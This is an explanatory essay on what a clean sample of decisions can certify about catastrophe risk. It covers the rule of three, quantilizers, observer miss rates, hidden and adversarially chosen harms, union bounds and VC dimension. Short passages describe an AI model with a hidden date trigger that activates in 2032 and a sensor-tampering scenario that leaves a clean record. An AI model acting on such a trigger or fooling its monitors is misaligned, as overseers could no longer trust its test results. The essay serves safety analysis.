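# Why a finite sample cannot rule out unspecified catastrophes without further assumptions

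## What it means to certify safety from a sample

Suppose the company that runs a regional power grid has a record of 10,000 decisions by its human operators, none of which led to a disaster. The company wants to install a software agent that acts much as the operators do but keeps running costs lower. Before switching it on, the managers want a guarantee that the agent won't cause a catastrophe. How strong a guarantee can they get if the 10,000 decisions are their only evidence?

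Statisticians call the core of this a zero-numerator problem, because the observed fraction of failures has zero as its numerator. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defines it as estimating the probability of an event that could conceivably happen but hasn't yet happened in the available data. If a few conditions hold, a record with no failures supports a modest guarantee against one disaster described beforehand. A much stronger guarantee, or one that covers disasters nobody has thought of, requires assumptions from outside the record.

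The operators are the *reference behaviour*, the trusted source of actions. Their *probability distribution*, P, gives each possible action a share that reflects how often they tend to take it, and the shares add up to one. An *event* is any set of actions, such as "actions that black out the whole region", and its probability is the sum of those actions' shares. Sampling is *independent* when each recorded decision is drawn from P and is unaffected by earlier draws, as with rolls of a die. A *clean sample* is a sample of n actions (here n is 10,000) in which nobody observed a catastrophe.

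The managers want a *certificate*, a statement computed from the sample that the probability of catastrophe is below a stated number. Samples vary by chance, so any procedure will sometimes issue a false certificate. The *confidence level*, written 1 − δ, is the share of repeated samples in which the procedure gives a true statement. If δ is 5%, the confidence level is 95%.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) illustrate this definition with a simulated walking robot in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. They counted a run as a failure if the robot's torso left a set height range, and computed an upper bound on the failure probability from 100 runs, with δ at 20%. They then repeated this 1,000 times with fresh runs. Some of the bounds were false because they fell below the robot's actual failure rate, which they had estimated from 10,000 runs.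 At least 80% were true, as the theory requires, but an engineer who had computed only one bound could not have known whether it was true.

According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, the 95% in "95% confidence" refers only to how often confidence statements would be right over very many studies, and only if every assumption behind them were correct. It is therefore a mistake to read it as "a 95% chance that this certificate is true". *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found this mistake in every population that researchers had investigated, including people with long experience and plenty of education.

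Where the baseline comes from matters most for agents that optimize mildly. An agent that maximizes its stated goal may find a strategy that no operator would have tried. The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer design, ranks the actions in the reference behaviour by the stated goal and picks at random from the best fraction q. Let a *cost function* assign each action a non-negative amount of harm, which nobody needs to have written down. The quantilizer never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the operators would, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference behaviour. *New paper*, an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gives this limit as 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The guarantee is relative, so it puts no known limit on harm unless we can bound the expected cost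 of the reference behaviour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the quantilizer to someone picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and then asks how to estimate the expected error. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, assumes that the demonstrators' own expected hidden loss is at most some number k. The intuition, in *when to use quantilization*, is that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes that they frequently make. That's reasonable for frequent mistakes, but teachers may not yet have made a mistake that leads to disaster once in 50,000 decisions, and someone still has to put a value on k.

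### A catastrophe named in advance

The easy case is a single catastrophe that the managers described before looking at the record, such as a blackout of the whole region. Let p be the probability, under P, that one decision causes the blackout. If the draws are independent, the probability that n decisions all avoid it is (1 − p)^n.

Now try some values. If p were 1 in 1,000, a run of 10,000 clean decisions would happen about once in 22,000 tries, so a clean record makes that value very hard to believe. If p were 1 in 100,000, the record would come out clean about 90% of the time, and seeing it clean is no evidence against that value at all. Somewhere in between lies the value at which a clean sample has probability exactly δ:

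(1 − p)^n = δ, which gives p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

The procedure is to report this value as the ceiling whenever the sample is clean. The certificate is false only if the true risk is at or above the ceiling, and in that case the sample comes out clean at most a fraction δ of the time. The procedure therefore issues a false certificate at most that often, so it has the right confidence level.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is nearly −p, so the ceiling is about ln(1/δ)/n. When δ is 5%, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, which rounds to 3. This gives the *rule of three*: after n clean trials, the risk is below 3/n at 95% confidence. For the grid operators, the ceiling is 3 in 10,000. The exact formula matters only for small samples. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for early medical trials, where n might be 20. If none of the 20 patients has a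 bad reaction, the ceiling is still nearly 14%.

As endoscopic surgery spread rapidly, surgeons were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their own series of operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the 3/n formula and the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper on it. The formula gives an upper limit on the risk, which shouldn't be mistaken for an estimate. Drug regulators tell companies to use this limit when they assign frequencies to certain side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes the paradoxical result that a side effect nobody saw can be listed as more common than it really is.

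Someone who wants a probability for p, rather than an upper limit from a procedure that is usually right, has to add a *prior*, which is a distribution over the possible values of p chosen before seeing the data. When the data contain no failures, the choice of prior has a large effect. A prior that treats all values of p as equally likely gives the operators a 95% upper limit of about 3 in 10,000. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who want to claim no prior knowledge, gives about 1.9 in 10,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicting advice and recommends putting real knowledge into the prior. That seems right where such knowledge exists, but the certificate then rests partly on that knowledge and not only on the 10,000 decisions.

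Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% raises the ceiling from 3/n to 4.6/n, and 99.9% raises it to 6.9/n, but lowering the ceiling tenfold at the same confidence level takes a sample ten times larger. The ceiling of 3 in 10,000 also applies only to the operators. A 0.01-quantilizer built on them could be a hundred times more likely to cause a catastrophe, so its ceiling is 3% per action, a risk few people would accept.

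Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for very small failure probabilities. Regulators and engineers have traditionally asked for a failure probability of 10^-7 to 10^-9 over a mission of one to ten hours in life-critical systems, such as aircraft controls. If the probability is 10^-9 over ten hours, the average time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so testing one copy of the system until it fails once would take 1,141,550 years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would reduce this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the price of such systems rarely allows more than ten. A single failure is also weak evidence. To distinguish a risk of 10^-9 from one of 10^-8 at conventional error rates, they needed three failures, which would take 342 years with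 10,000 copies. The rule of three gives a similar figure, since 3 billion ten-hour missions without a failure amount to about 3.4 million years of operation.

Testing can demonstrate modest levels of reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) states that 99% confidence in a failure probability of 10^-3 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, and 10^-4 requires about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. Littlewood also distinguishes how reliable a system is from how reliable anyone can show it to be before using it. Some systems have gone on to excellent records in service. The grid operators, too, may be a thousand times safer than 3 in 10,000, but that is hard to know beforehand.

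### Two worlds with the same sample

A cleverer procedure can't get more out of the same 10,000 decisions, and the proof is short. Arguments of the same form appear throughout learning theory.

Suppose the operators' risk of causing the blackout is either exactly zero or 1/n, here 1 in 10,000, and their habits are otherwise the same. If the risk is zero, every sample is clean. If it is 1/n, a sample of size n is still clean with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which for any large n is close to 1/e, or about 37%. A clean sample looks the same in both cases, so no method of analysis can tell from the sample alone which case produced it.

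Any rule for guessing which world one is in answers "risky" on a clean sample with some probability r, since the rule may be randomized. It is wrong with probability r in the safe world and with probability at least 0.37 × (1 − r) in the risky world, so the two error rates add up to at least 37% whatever r is. A rule that never raises a false alarm will therefore miss the danger in the risky world at least 37% of the time.

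The same reasoning, with any risk ε in place of 1/n, shows that no one can improve on the zero-failure bound. Suppose a procedure certifies that the risk is below ε whenever the sample contains no failures. If the risk is exactly ε, that certificate is false, and the procedure issues it with probability (1 − ε)^n. This probability is at most δ only if ε is at least 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the zero-failure bound. Vincent and colleagues' bound on failure probability reduces to the same formula when there are no failures. They note that their bound matches the classical Clopper–Pearson interval, which no method can improve on without randomization.

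The managers can distinguish the two worlds only with information from outside the sample. If the grid has a physical interlock that stops any single command from cutting off more than one district, they can rule out the risky world. They would know about the interlock from the wiring, even without any record.

Butler and Finelli describe an engineering case where people were tempted to rule out the risky world without that kind of knowledge. A popular way to make software reliable is to have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only when two versions fail on the same input. Suppose there are three versions, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the system has a failure probability of about 3 × 10^-10 per hour, which is far too small to establish by testing. But suppose two versions fail together at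 a rate of 10^-7 per hour, because programmers find the same inputs hard. A 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. That record would look the same as one from a system whose versions fail independently, and an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

There is some evidence that different versions of a program do not fail independently, at least for less reliable programs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli report, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can refute the independence assumption where failures are common enough to count, but can never confirm it for systems that hardly ever fail. The tiny failure probability came almost entirely from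 assuming independence, which no feasible amount of testing could check for such a system.

### Distribution-free does not mean assumption-free

The zero-failure bound does not depend on the shape of P. The operators could have two options or two billion, with any pattern of habits, and the bound would still be 3/n. Statisticians call such a bound *distribution-free*. This generality is a strength, but the bound still requires assumptions.

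Vincent and colleagues' bounds hold for a finite number of runs and require no knowledge of the distribution. They depend only on the number of runs and on δ, so they apply equally to a simple robot and to a hand with 20 moving joints. But the bounds rest on two assumptions. The simulator must exactly reproduce the randomness that the robot will meet in use, and the runs must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Vincent and colleagues openly acknowledge that these assumptions "will never exactly hold in practice".

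Vincent and colleagues also measured what happens when the simulator is wrong. For a simulated running robot, they computed a ceiling on a high percentile of its cost, then let the robot's starting position vary more than the simulator had allowed for. A smaller share of the bounds then held. To correct for this, they assume a limit, α, on how far the real failure probability can exceed the simulated one, and widen the bound to match. With zero failures in the sample, the ceiling on the failure probability becomes α plus the old ceiling. If the grid's managers grant that the real risk might exceed the recorded one by up to 1 in 1,000, the ceiling they can certify rises from 3 in 10,000 to 13 in 10,000. More sampling cannot bring it below 10 in 10,000, because that part is assumed rather than estimated from the sample. Vincent and colleagues admit that choosing α may be hard.

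The grid company's certificate depends on the same conditions, even though the formula doesn't state them. One of them is independence. Suppose the 10,000 decisions came from 100 operators who made 100 each, and that an operator is dangerous because of a lasting misunderstanding of the system, which would have shown up somewhere in those 100 decisions. The company has then tested only 100 operators, and the valid upper bound on the share of dangerous ones is 3 in 100. Nothing in the formula prevents the company from using 10,000 for n, which gives a bound a hundred times smaller.

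The source also has to stay the same. If the record covers mild summers and the agent starts work before a hard winter, 3/n is a ceiling only on the risk in mild summers. Butler and Finelli point out that when the failure probability changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing. Littlewood adds that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. In the licensing of Sizewell B, the tests were intensive but not representative of the demands the reactor would make in operation, so the assessors couldn't derive a failure probability from the results. They relied on expert judgement instead, which supported a claim of 10^-3 rather than the 10^-4 that the original safety case had called for.

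Finally, someone has to be able to detect a failure when it happens. A zero in the record may mean that there were no blackouts, that nobody logged them, or that the damage takes five years to appear and the record is two years old. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers followed for how long, before accepting a report of zero adverse events. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients but not for how thoroughly anyone looked. If the operators' log would have caught only half of the blackouts, the ceiling on the true risk doubles to 6 in 10,000. A region-wide blackout is hard to miss, though, and the managers had named it in advance, so they knew what to look for.

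## Three meanings of "unspecified catastrophe"

The managers' harder worry is a disaster that nobody specified. Whether a sample can bound the risk of such a disaster depends on what "unspecified" means. The catastrophe may be *recognizable*, meaning that nobody described it beforehand but anyone who saw it would know it was a catastrophe. It may be *hidden*, leaving no sign in the record because the harm is delayed, concealed or not yet understood. Or it may be *chosen afterwards*, by a person or search process that has seen the sample. A clean record of 10,000 decisions gives the full guarantee of 3 in 10,000 against a recognizable catastrophe and none against a hidden one. For one chosen afterwards, the same formula can give a badly wrong answer.

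### Recognizable but undescribed

Suppose one switching sequence makes the voltage oscillate until a generator shakes itself apart. Nobody at the company has imagined this, but if it had happened during the 10,000 decisions, everyone would have heard about it. Let A be the set of all decisions whose consequences a competent observer would call catastrophic on seeing them. Nobody can list the members of A, but it is still a definite set, because the physics of the grid and the observer's standards determined its members before anyone drew the sample.

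The proof of the zero-failure bound also works when p is the probability of A under P. As in the blackout case, p is unknown, and the proof doesn't use a description of A. It requires only that A is fixed and that somebody can tell whether the sample contains any element of A. Since the proof works for every fixed set, it works for the right one even if we don't know which set that is.

The bound doesn't weaken when A includes many kinds of catastrophe. A contains blackouts, wrecked generators, floods from a mismanaged dam and anything else that would horrify the observer, and the 3 in 10,000 covers all of them together. A thousand separate certificates for a thousand disasters would add up to a much weaker guarantee, but A is one set and needs only one certificate. So a finite sample can bound the risk of catastrophes nobody thought of, provided the observer would recognize them. It can't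 show that this risk is below one in a billion, but it couldn't show that for the blackout alone either.

The observer's standards must stay fixed. If the managers read in the record that a dam partly failed one night, and then decide that partial failures don't count, they have changed A to fit the sample and the proof no longer applies.

### How good the observer has to be

An observer who can tell a catastrophe from an ordinary bad day is already specifying what counts as a catastrophe, even if her criterion exists only in her head. This narrows the result, because the managers still need someone who has a criterion, whether or not they write it down.

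Radiology is a good test of how well people recognize problems they weren't told to look for. Hospitals expect radiologists to report "incidental findings", such as a lung nodule on a scan ordered to look for pneumonia. But *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists train to detect these findings and don't typically stumble on them. Without such training, people can miss things that are obvious once somebody points them out. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews an online survey in which only 34 of 699 participants mentioned a gorilla's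 head in a chest X-ray.

The effect on the certificate is easy to calculate. Let m be the *miss rate*, the probability that the observer fails to notice a catastrophe in the record. One decision then produces a catastrophe that she notices with probability p(1 − m), so the record looks clean with probability (1 − p(1 − m))^n. Setting this equal to δ gives

p ≈ ln(1/δ) / (n(1 − m)), or about 3/(n(1 − m)) at 95% confidence.

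*Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* (Michael, Smith and colleagues, 2018) also allows for imperfect tests when estimating whether villages in Uganda and Nigeria are free of parasitic worms.

If an observer misses a tenth of all catastrophes, the grid operators' ceiling rises only slightly, from 3 to 3.3 in 10,000. It would rise much more if the observer missed most of them, reaching 18 in 10,000 at the 24 radiologists' miss rate of five in six, and about 62 in 10,000 at the miss rate in the online survey.

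A clean record contains no information about the miss rate m. Veterinarians face the same problem when they certify that a country is free of a cattle disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that if the country really is free of the disease, the survey data contain only true negatives and false alarms, which give no information about how often the test misses a sick animal. The managers would have to measure m on real or staged catastrophes. By the zero-failure bound, they would need to detect all of 59 such catastrophes to show with 95% confidence that m is below 5%. Since the bounds on m and on the risk could each be wrong 5% of the time, this would leave 90% confidence that both hold.

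*Removable Defects* (2026) points out that a well-run system stops producing labelled catastrophes, so the examples have to come from history, simulation or the failures of others. Somebody has to describe a catastrophe before it can be staged, so an observer could catch all 59 staged examples and still miss a kind that nobody has described.

Staged tests also overstate how well an observer detects catastrophes if they contain too many of them, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In an artificial baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind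 wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 volunteers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that one team tried seven remedies, including a second searcher, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. False alarms matter less for the grid company, whose engineers can investigate each one. But an inspector who reads 10,000 uneventful log entries is searching under the conditions in which people perform worst.

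The formula also assumes that misses are independent. Suppose instead that one inspector reads the whole record, and with probability m she has a blind spot that makes her miss every catastrophe in it. The record then looks clean with probability at least m, however long it is and however dangerous the operators are. If m is 10%, no number of decisions can support a certificate at more than 90% confidence. Several inspectors would help, unless they share the blind spot, as Butler and Finelli's separately written programs shared difficult inputs.

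Even weak correlation between observations raises the necessary sample size. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a survey that visits all 75 households in each village it selects. With a correlation of 0.2 between households in the same village, the survey needs 15.8 times as many households as an independent sample would. Log entries that one tired inspector reads in one sitting may be correlated in the same way.

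### Harm that leaves no sign

As m approaches 1, the ceiling of 3/(n(1 − m)) rises above 100% and becomes useless. The two-world argument shows that no other method does better.

Suppose the operators regularly order crews to top up transformers with a certain fluid. The fluid is harmless in one world, but in another it seeps into the groundwater and causes a wave of cancers 20 years later. The operators have the same habits in both worlds, so any given record is as likely in one as in the other. The two error rates of any rule for telling the worlds apart therefore add up to exactly 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin. A larger sample would have lowered this sum for the blackout, but here it would stay at 100% after another million decisions, even if the operators use the fluid in half of them.

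The zero-failure bound is technically still valid for hidden harm. If none of the 10,000 decisions causes cancer, the bound is 3 in 10,000. But the managers know only that nobody has seen any cancers, and the decisions could still have caused some.

A slow poison can become recognizable over time. Suppose someone knows that the fluid does its damage within 20 years, that 2,000 of the decisions are older than that, and that doctors have been watching for the disease. Those 2,000 decisions support a ceiling of 3 in 2,000, or 15 in 10,000. A blood test that revealed exposure within weeks would let the managers use nearly the whole record. Both methods require knowledge of this particular poison, and for a poison that nobody suspects, there is no blood test and no known limit on the delay.

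A latent software fault is harder to classify. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes an AI model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Everyone might recognize the failure when it came, but no record from before 2032 contains it. If the managers count "install this release" as the action, the harm is a delayed consequence of something in the record, like the poison. If they count each of the model's outputs as a separate action, the certificate is true of the outputs before 2032 but is wrongly applied to later ones. Testers could set the clock forward, but only if they already suspected a date. An ordinary bug that randomly affects one input in 500, by contrast, would almost certainly have shown up in 10,000 trials.

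The record itself may also be corrupt. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes SmartVault, an imaginary AI system trained to make a diamond appear to stay in its room. A thief who tampers with the sensors can take the diamond without changing the picture, so a successful theft produces a clean record. The group hopes that even skilled tampering would get caught once in a trillion times, and that engineers could calculate this probability by analysing the system. Sampling can't make use of a catch rate that low, because the managers would need about 3 trillion clean decisions before their ceiling even fell below 100%.

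Standards can also change over time. Suppose that in every heatwave the operators cut power to the poorest districts first, and everyone at the time considers this routine. Fifty years later, historians call it a catastrophe. If the log shows which districts lost power and when, the historians can reread it and find that it was never clean by their standards. The old certificate was correct about the decisions that inspectors of its own day would recognize as catastrophic, but those are a different set. The definition "whatever an observer would later call a catastrophe" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which observer and how much later. The managers can extend their certificate to the judgement of a wiser future only by assuming that today's inspectors would already notice a good share of what the future will condemn, which is an assumption about m that they can't test.

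### Catastrophes chosen after the sample

Now suppose a saboteur reads the record and wires explosives to every switch the operators never touched. None of the recorded decisions would have set off an explosion. If the operators choose evenly among a million switches, 10,000 decisions cover at most 1% of them, so the next decision sets off an explosion with probability at least 99%. The formula 3/n would give an upper bound of 0.03%.

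The 95% confidence applies separately to each catastrophe class fixed before the sample is drawn. If someone fixes a class and then draws the sample, the sample will mislead them about that class at most 5% of the time, but it may still mislead them about some other class. Similarly, every ticket in a lottery can have a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and there can still be a winner every week. The error is to apply the 95% confidence to the saboteur's class, because the saboteur chooses it after the sample is drawn, like someone who buys a ticket after the draw.

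The same thing can happen without malice. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) allows for systems whose developers have tuned them to pass a zero-failure test. If the developers tuned on other data and the test uses a fresh sample, the system is fixed before the sample is drawn and the bound holds. If they kept adjusting the system until it passed on this particular sample, they removed the faults the sample revealed but may have left all the others. A new sample drawn after the last adjustment makes the bound valid again. It would also expose the saboteur, provided he had made his last change and a failure during the test would not destroy the company.

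An optimizer creates a related difficulty because it changes which actions occur, even though the same actions remain catastrophic. If a software agent searches for cheaper ways to run the grid, the certificate remains true of the operators, but the agent may settle on an action that no operator ever took, and the record has no evidence about that action. People who attack AI systems search in the same way. The Alignment Research Center warns that users may look for harmful inputs with more resources than the testers had. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, accept that testers are unlikely to think of every strategy for causing disaster, so developers have to argue that the testers are good enough compared with the attackers. To cover choices made after the sample, the managers need either a bound that holds for many classes at once or a limit on how far the agent can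 depart from the operators' habits.

### What naming the event buys

Although the zero-failure bound doesn't require a description, writing one is still worthwhile, because it opens up methods that reach far below 3/n.

One of these is *importance sampling*. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million. An engineer builds an altered version of the system in which the event happens half the time. She gives each occurrence a small weight equal to its probability in the real system divided by its probability in the altered one, and the weighted average over all runs estimates the original risk. She must be able to calculate both probabilities, which is possible for a simulator or a language model but not for human operators. She also needs an *indicator*, a rule that decides for each run whether the event occurred. An observer who would recognize a catastrophe on seeing it could score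 the runs, but the engineer wouldn't know how to alter the system to make catastrophes more likely.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) applied this to two language models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They first fixed the indicator. Then they adjusted each model's parameters to make the event more common, using a smoother score that rises as the event gets closer and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Finally, they drew new texts from the altered model and reweighted them.

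They tested 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion. In the simplest kind, a given token (a word or piece of a word) appears somewhere in the text. For such events with probabilities below 10^-7, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, even after counting the computing time for altering the model. In one set of these tests, on texts of 50 tokens, it needed about 1,100 texts to come within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. The gains were much smaller for events that required three different tokens, at most 35-fold when the order mattered and 11-fold when it didn't. For the more common of these three-token events, plain sampling was more efficient.

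Unlike the zero-failure bound, which is an upper limit, these results are estimates. If the altered model never takes some route to the event, the estimate can be far too low without any sign of the error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they observe can't be used to rule out such unseen routes. They could check their accuracy only because they chose events whose true probabilities they could establish separately. According to Yang and colleagues, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, studied harmful outputs, which are closer to real concerns, but at probabilities around one in 10,000 and with a method that requires initial examples of the harm.

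The Alignment Research Center hopes to do without examples by analysing the model's internal workings. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of a report is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40. A similar independence assumption failed for Butler and Finelli's voting programs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defends independence as a default guess that people should revise when they find a connection, but also shows that it can fail badly. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent suggests infinitely many such pairs, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. The paper also warns that an adversary who picks which arguments to present can make such an estimate worse than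 a naive guess, a weakness that valid proofs don't have.

A formal proof can reduce the probability of an event to zero within the model it describes, but a proof checker can only check a written statement. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask developers to break the claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe" into concrete outcomes, such as the system's files never leaving a server. The grid's engineers could prove that no single command cuts off more than one district, but to prove that no command does anything terrible, they would first need a written definition of "anything terrible." For a recognizable disaster missing from their list, the company still has only its upper bound of 3 in 10,000.

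## Multiple comparisons over all possible catastrophes

To cover a catastrophe that someone chooses after seeing the sample, the managers would need a *simultaneous guarantee*, a bound that holds for many catastrophe classes at once. This is difficult because the more claims someone checks against the same data, the more likely one of them is to look good by chance alone. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons.

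Let F be a family of catastrophe classes. The managers want a number ε, as small as possible, such that in at least 95% of samples, every class in F that contains no sampled action has probability below ε. The zero-failure bound is weaker because it gives this 95% guarantee only for each class separately. The 5% of samples in which it fails may differ from class to class, so it may fail for at least one class in more than 5% of samples.

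### The set of everything not sampled

If F contains every possible set of actions, the guarantee fails whenever no single action has positive probability. Suppose each decision sets a generator's output to an exact number of megawatts, with unlimited decimal places, and P spreads its probability smoothly over a range. Each exact value then has probability zero, and so does the set of 10,000 sampled values. Let U be the set of all other values. The guarantee has to cover U because U contains no sampled action, but U has probability 1. Any ceiling below 100% is therefore false for every sample, however large.

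U is an ordinary range with 10,000 points missing. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, make the same point about open sets, which on a line are unions of intervals without their endpoints. Under a uniform distribution, no finite set of points has a point in every open set of a given size. If the log rounds outputs to whole megawatts, values repeat and U may be much smaller, but estimating the total probability of the unseen values is a separate problem.

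One might object that nobody fears U. It contains nearly everything the operators will do tomorrow, almost all of it harmless, and it counts as a "catastrophe" only because someone defined the term, after seeing the sample, to cover every action not in the record. The managers could reasonably ask for protection only against classes that somebody could have stated before the sample was taken.

Stating the family of sets before seeing the sample helps, but it isn't enough. Anyone could have stated the family "all sets that leave out at most 10,000 values" beforehand, and it contains U. The family also has to be small in some sense, most simply by having a finite number of members.

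### The price of a longer list

Take one class whose probability is ε or more. All n sampled decisions avoid it with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). If the family has K classes, the chance that the sample avoids at least one class this large is at most K times that, because the chance that at least one of several things happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. Setting K·e^(−εn) equal to δ gives

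ε = (ln K + ln(1/δ))/n.

This is the *union bound*, which holds no matter how the classes overlap. Blumer and colleagues state it as a sample size for a learner who must choose among K hypotheses.

For the grid's 10,000 decisions at 95% confidence, one class costs 3 in 10,000, as before. A million classes cost about 17 in 10,000, so preparing for a million times as many disasters raises the ceiling less than sixfold. With 2^1000 classes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, the ceiling is about 7%. At roughly 2^14,400 classes the formula reaches 100% and the certificate is empty. (Without the approximation by e^(−εn), the ceiling at that point is 63% and creeps up from there, which is hardly more useful.)

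Covering many possible catastrophes at once can require a looser bound than covering one, however careful the proof. Suppose the log records a million yes-or-no features of each decision, such as whether the operator touched a certain relay within a minute of a certain alarm. Suppose also that each feature is present in 1 decision in 1,000, independently of the others. A given feature is absent from all 10,000 decisions with probability 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so about 45 of the million features never appear. The zero-failure bound would put the rate of each of these 45 below 3 in 10,000, when the true rate is 10 in 10,000.

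If a design flaw tied a catastrophe to one particular feature before the sample was drawn, the chance that this feature is among the 45 absent ones is only 1 in 22,000, so the managers risk little by using the single-class bound. But someone who searches the record for an absent feature will practically always find one.

The union bound's ceiling of 17 in 10,000 holds for all 45 features, and it couldn't be much lower. If each feature were present in about 16.8 of every 10,000 decisions, then in 5% of samples at least one feature would be absent, so any fixed ceiling noticeably below 16.8 would be false too often.

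But the guarantee covers each feature separately. If a saboteur wires explosives to all 45 absent features at once, the class of decisions that set them off isn't on the list of a million, and the next decision falls in that class with probability 4.4%, about 26 times the ceiling. To cover this case, the managers would have to add every combination of up to 45 features to the family. K then rises to about 10^214 and the ceiling to about 5%, just above 4.4%.

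### Infinite families that cost little

Counting classes can also overstate the correction needed for multiple comparisons. Suppose a generator fails whenever its output reaches an unknown limit x. There are infinitely many possible limits, so ln K is infinite and the union bound is useless. But these classes are nested. Among those with probability at least ε, the smallest lies inside all the others, so a sample that hits the smallest hits them all. The managers therefore need the bound for only that class, and 3 in 10,000 covers every possible limit.

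The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how freely a family of classes can separate points. A family *shatters* a group of points if, for every subset of the group, it has a class that contains that subset and none of the group's other points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the family shatters.

Suppose, for example, that a turbine shakes itself apart at speeds between a and b, both unknown. The family consists of all such bands. It shatters the pair of recorded speeds 2,990 and 3,000 revolutions per minute, because some band contains both, some band contains neither, and for each speed some band contains it alone. If 3,010 is added, bands can pick out only seven of the eight subsets, because any band that contains 2,990 and 3,010 also contains 3,000. The same is true of any three speeds, so the family shatters no set of three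 and its VC dimension is 2. The family of upper limits has VC dimension 1.

Blumer and colleagues give the dimension of several other families. The family of unions of up to s separate bands has dimension 2s. If a catastrophe requires each of m measured quantities to lie in its own band, the dimension is 2m. If a flat boundary separates the dangerous combinations of m quantities from the safe ones, the dimension is m + 1. A finite family of K classes has dimension at most log2 K, since shattering d points requires 2^d different classes. The family of all finite unions of bands has infinite dimension.

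In the main theorem, a learner sees random points, each labeled by whether it belongs to an unknown set, and picks any set in the family that agrees with all the labels. The theorem bounds how often that set misclassifies new points. To turn this into a safety certificate, let the unknown set be empty, so that every label is "no". The sets that agree with the labels are then the catastrophe classes that contain no sampled action, and each one's error is its probability under P.

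The proof uses an imaginary second sample of n decisions:

1. Suppose some class with probability at least ε is absent from the real sample. It will then usually appear at least εn/2 times in the imaginary one.
2. The 2n decisions are independent, so every order of them is equally likely. For a given class, the chance that a random shuffle puts all those appearances in the second half is at most 2^(−εn/2).
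3. Two classes that contain the same members of the 2n decisions behave identically in the shuffle, so the union bound has to count them only once.

The dimension matters in the third step. A family of dimension 2 can pick out at most 200,010,001 different subsets of 20,000 decisions, out of 2^20,000 possible subsets. The chance of failure is at most twice that number times 2^(−εn/2), and setting this equal to 5% gives a ceiling of about 66 in 10,000 for every possible band at once. This is 22 times the single-class ceiling, even though the family has infinitely many members.

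In its packaged form, the theorem of Blumer and colleagues requires a sample of at least

n = max( (4/ε) log2(2/δ), (8d/ε) log2(13/ε) )

for a family of dimension d. The ceiling therefore shrinks roughly like (d log n)/n. Haussler and Welzl (1987), in *ε-nets and simplex range queries*, had proved a nearly identical result for samples from a finite set of points, with 8d/ε in place of 13/ε inside the logarithm. They wanted to search geometric databases quickly, and Blumer and colleagues extended the argument to arbitrary distributions.

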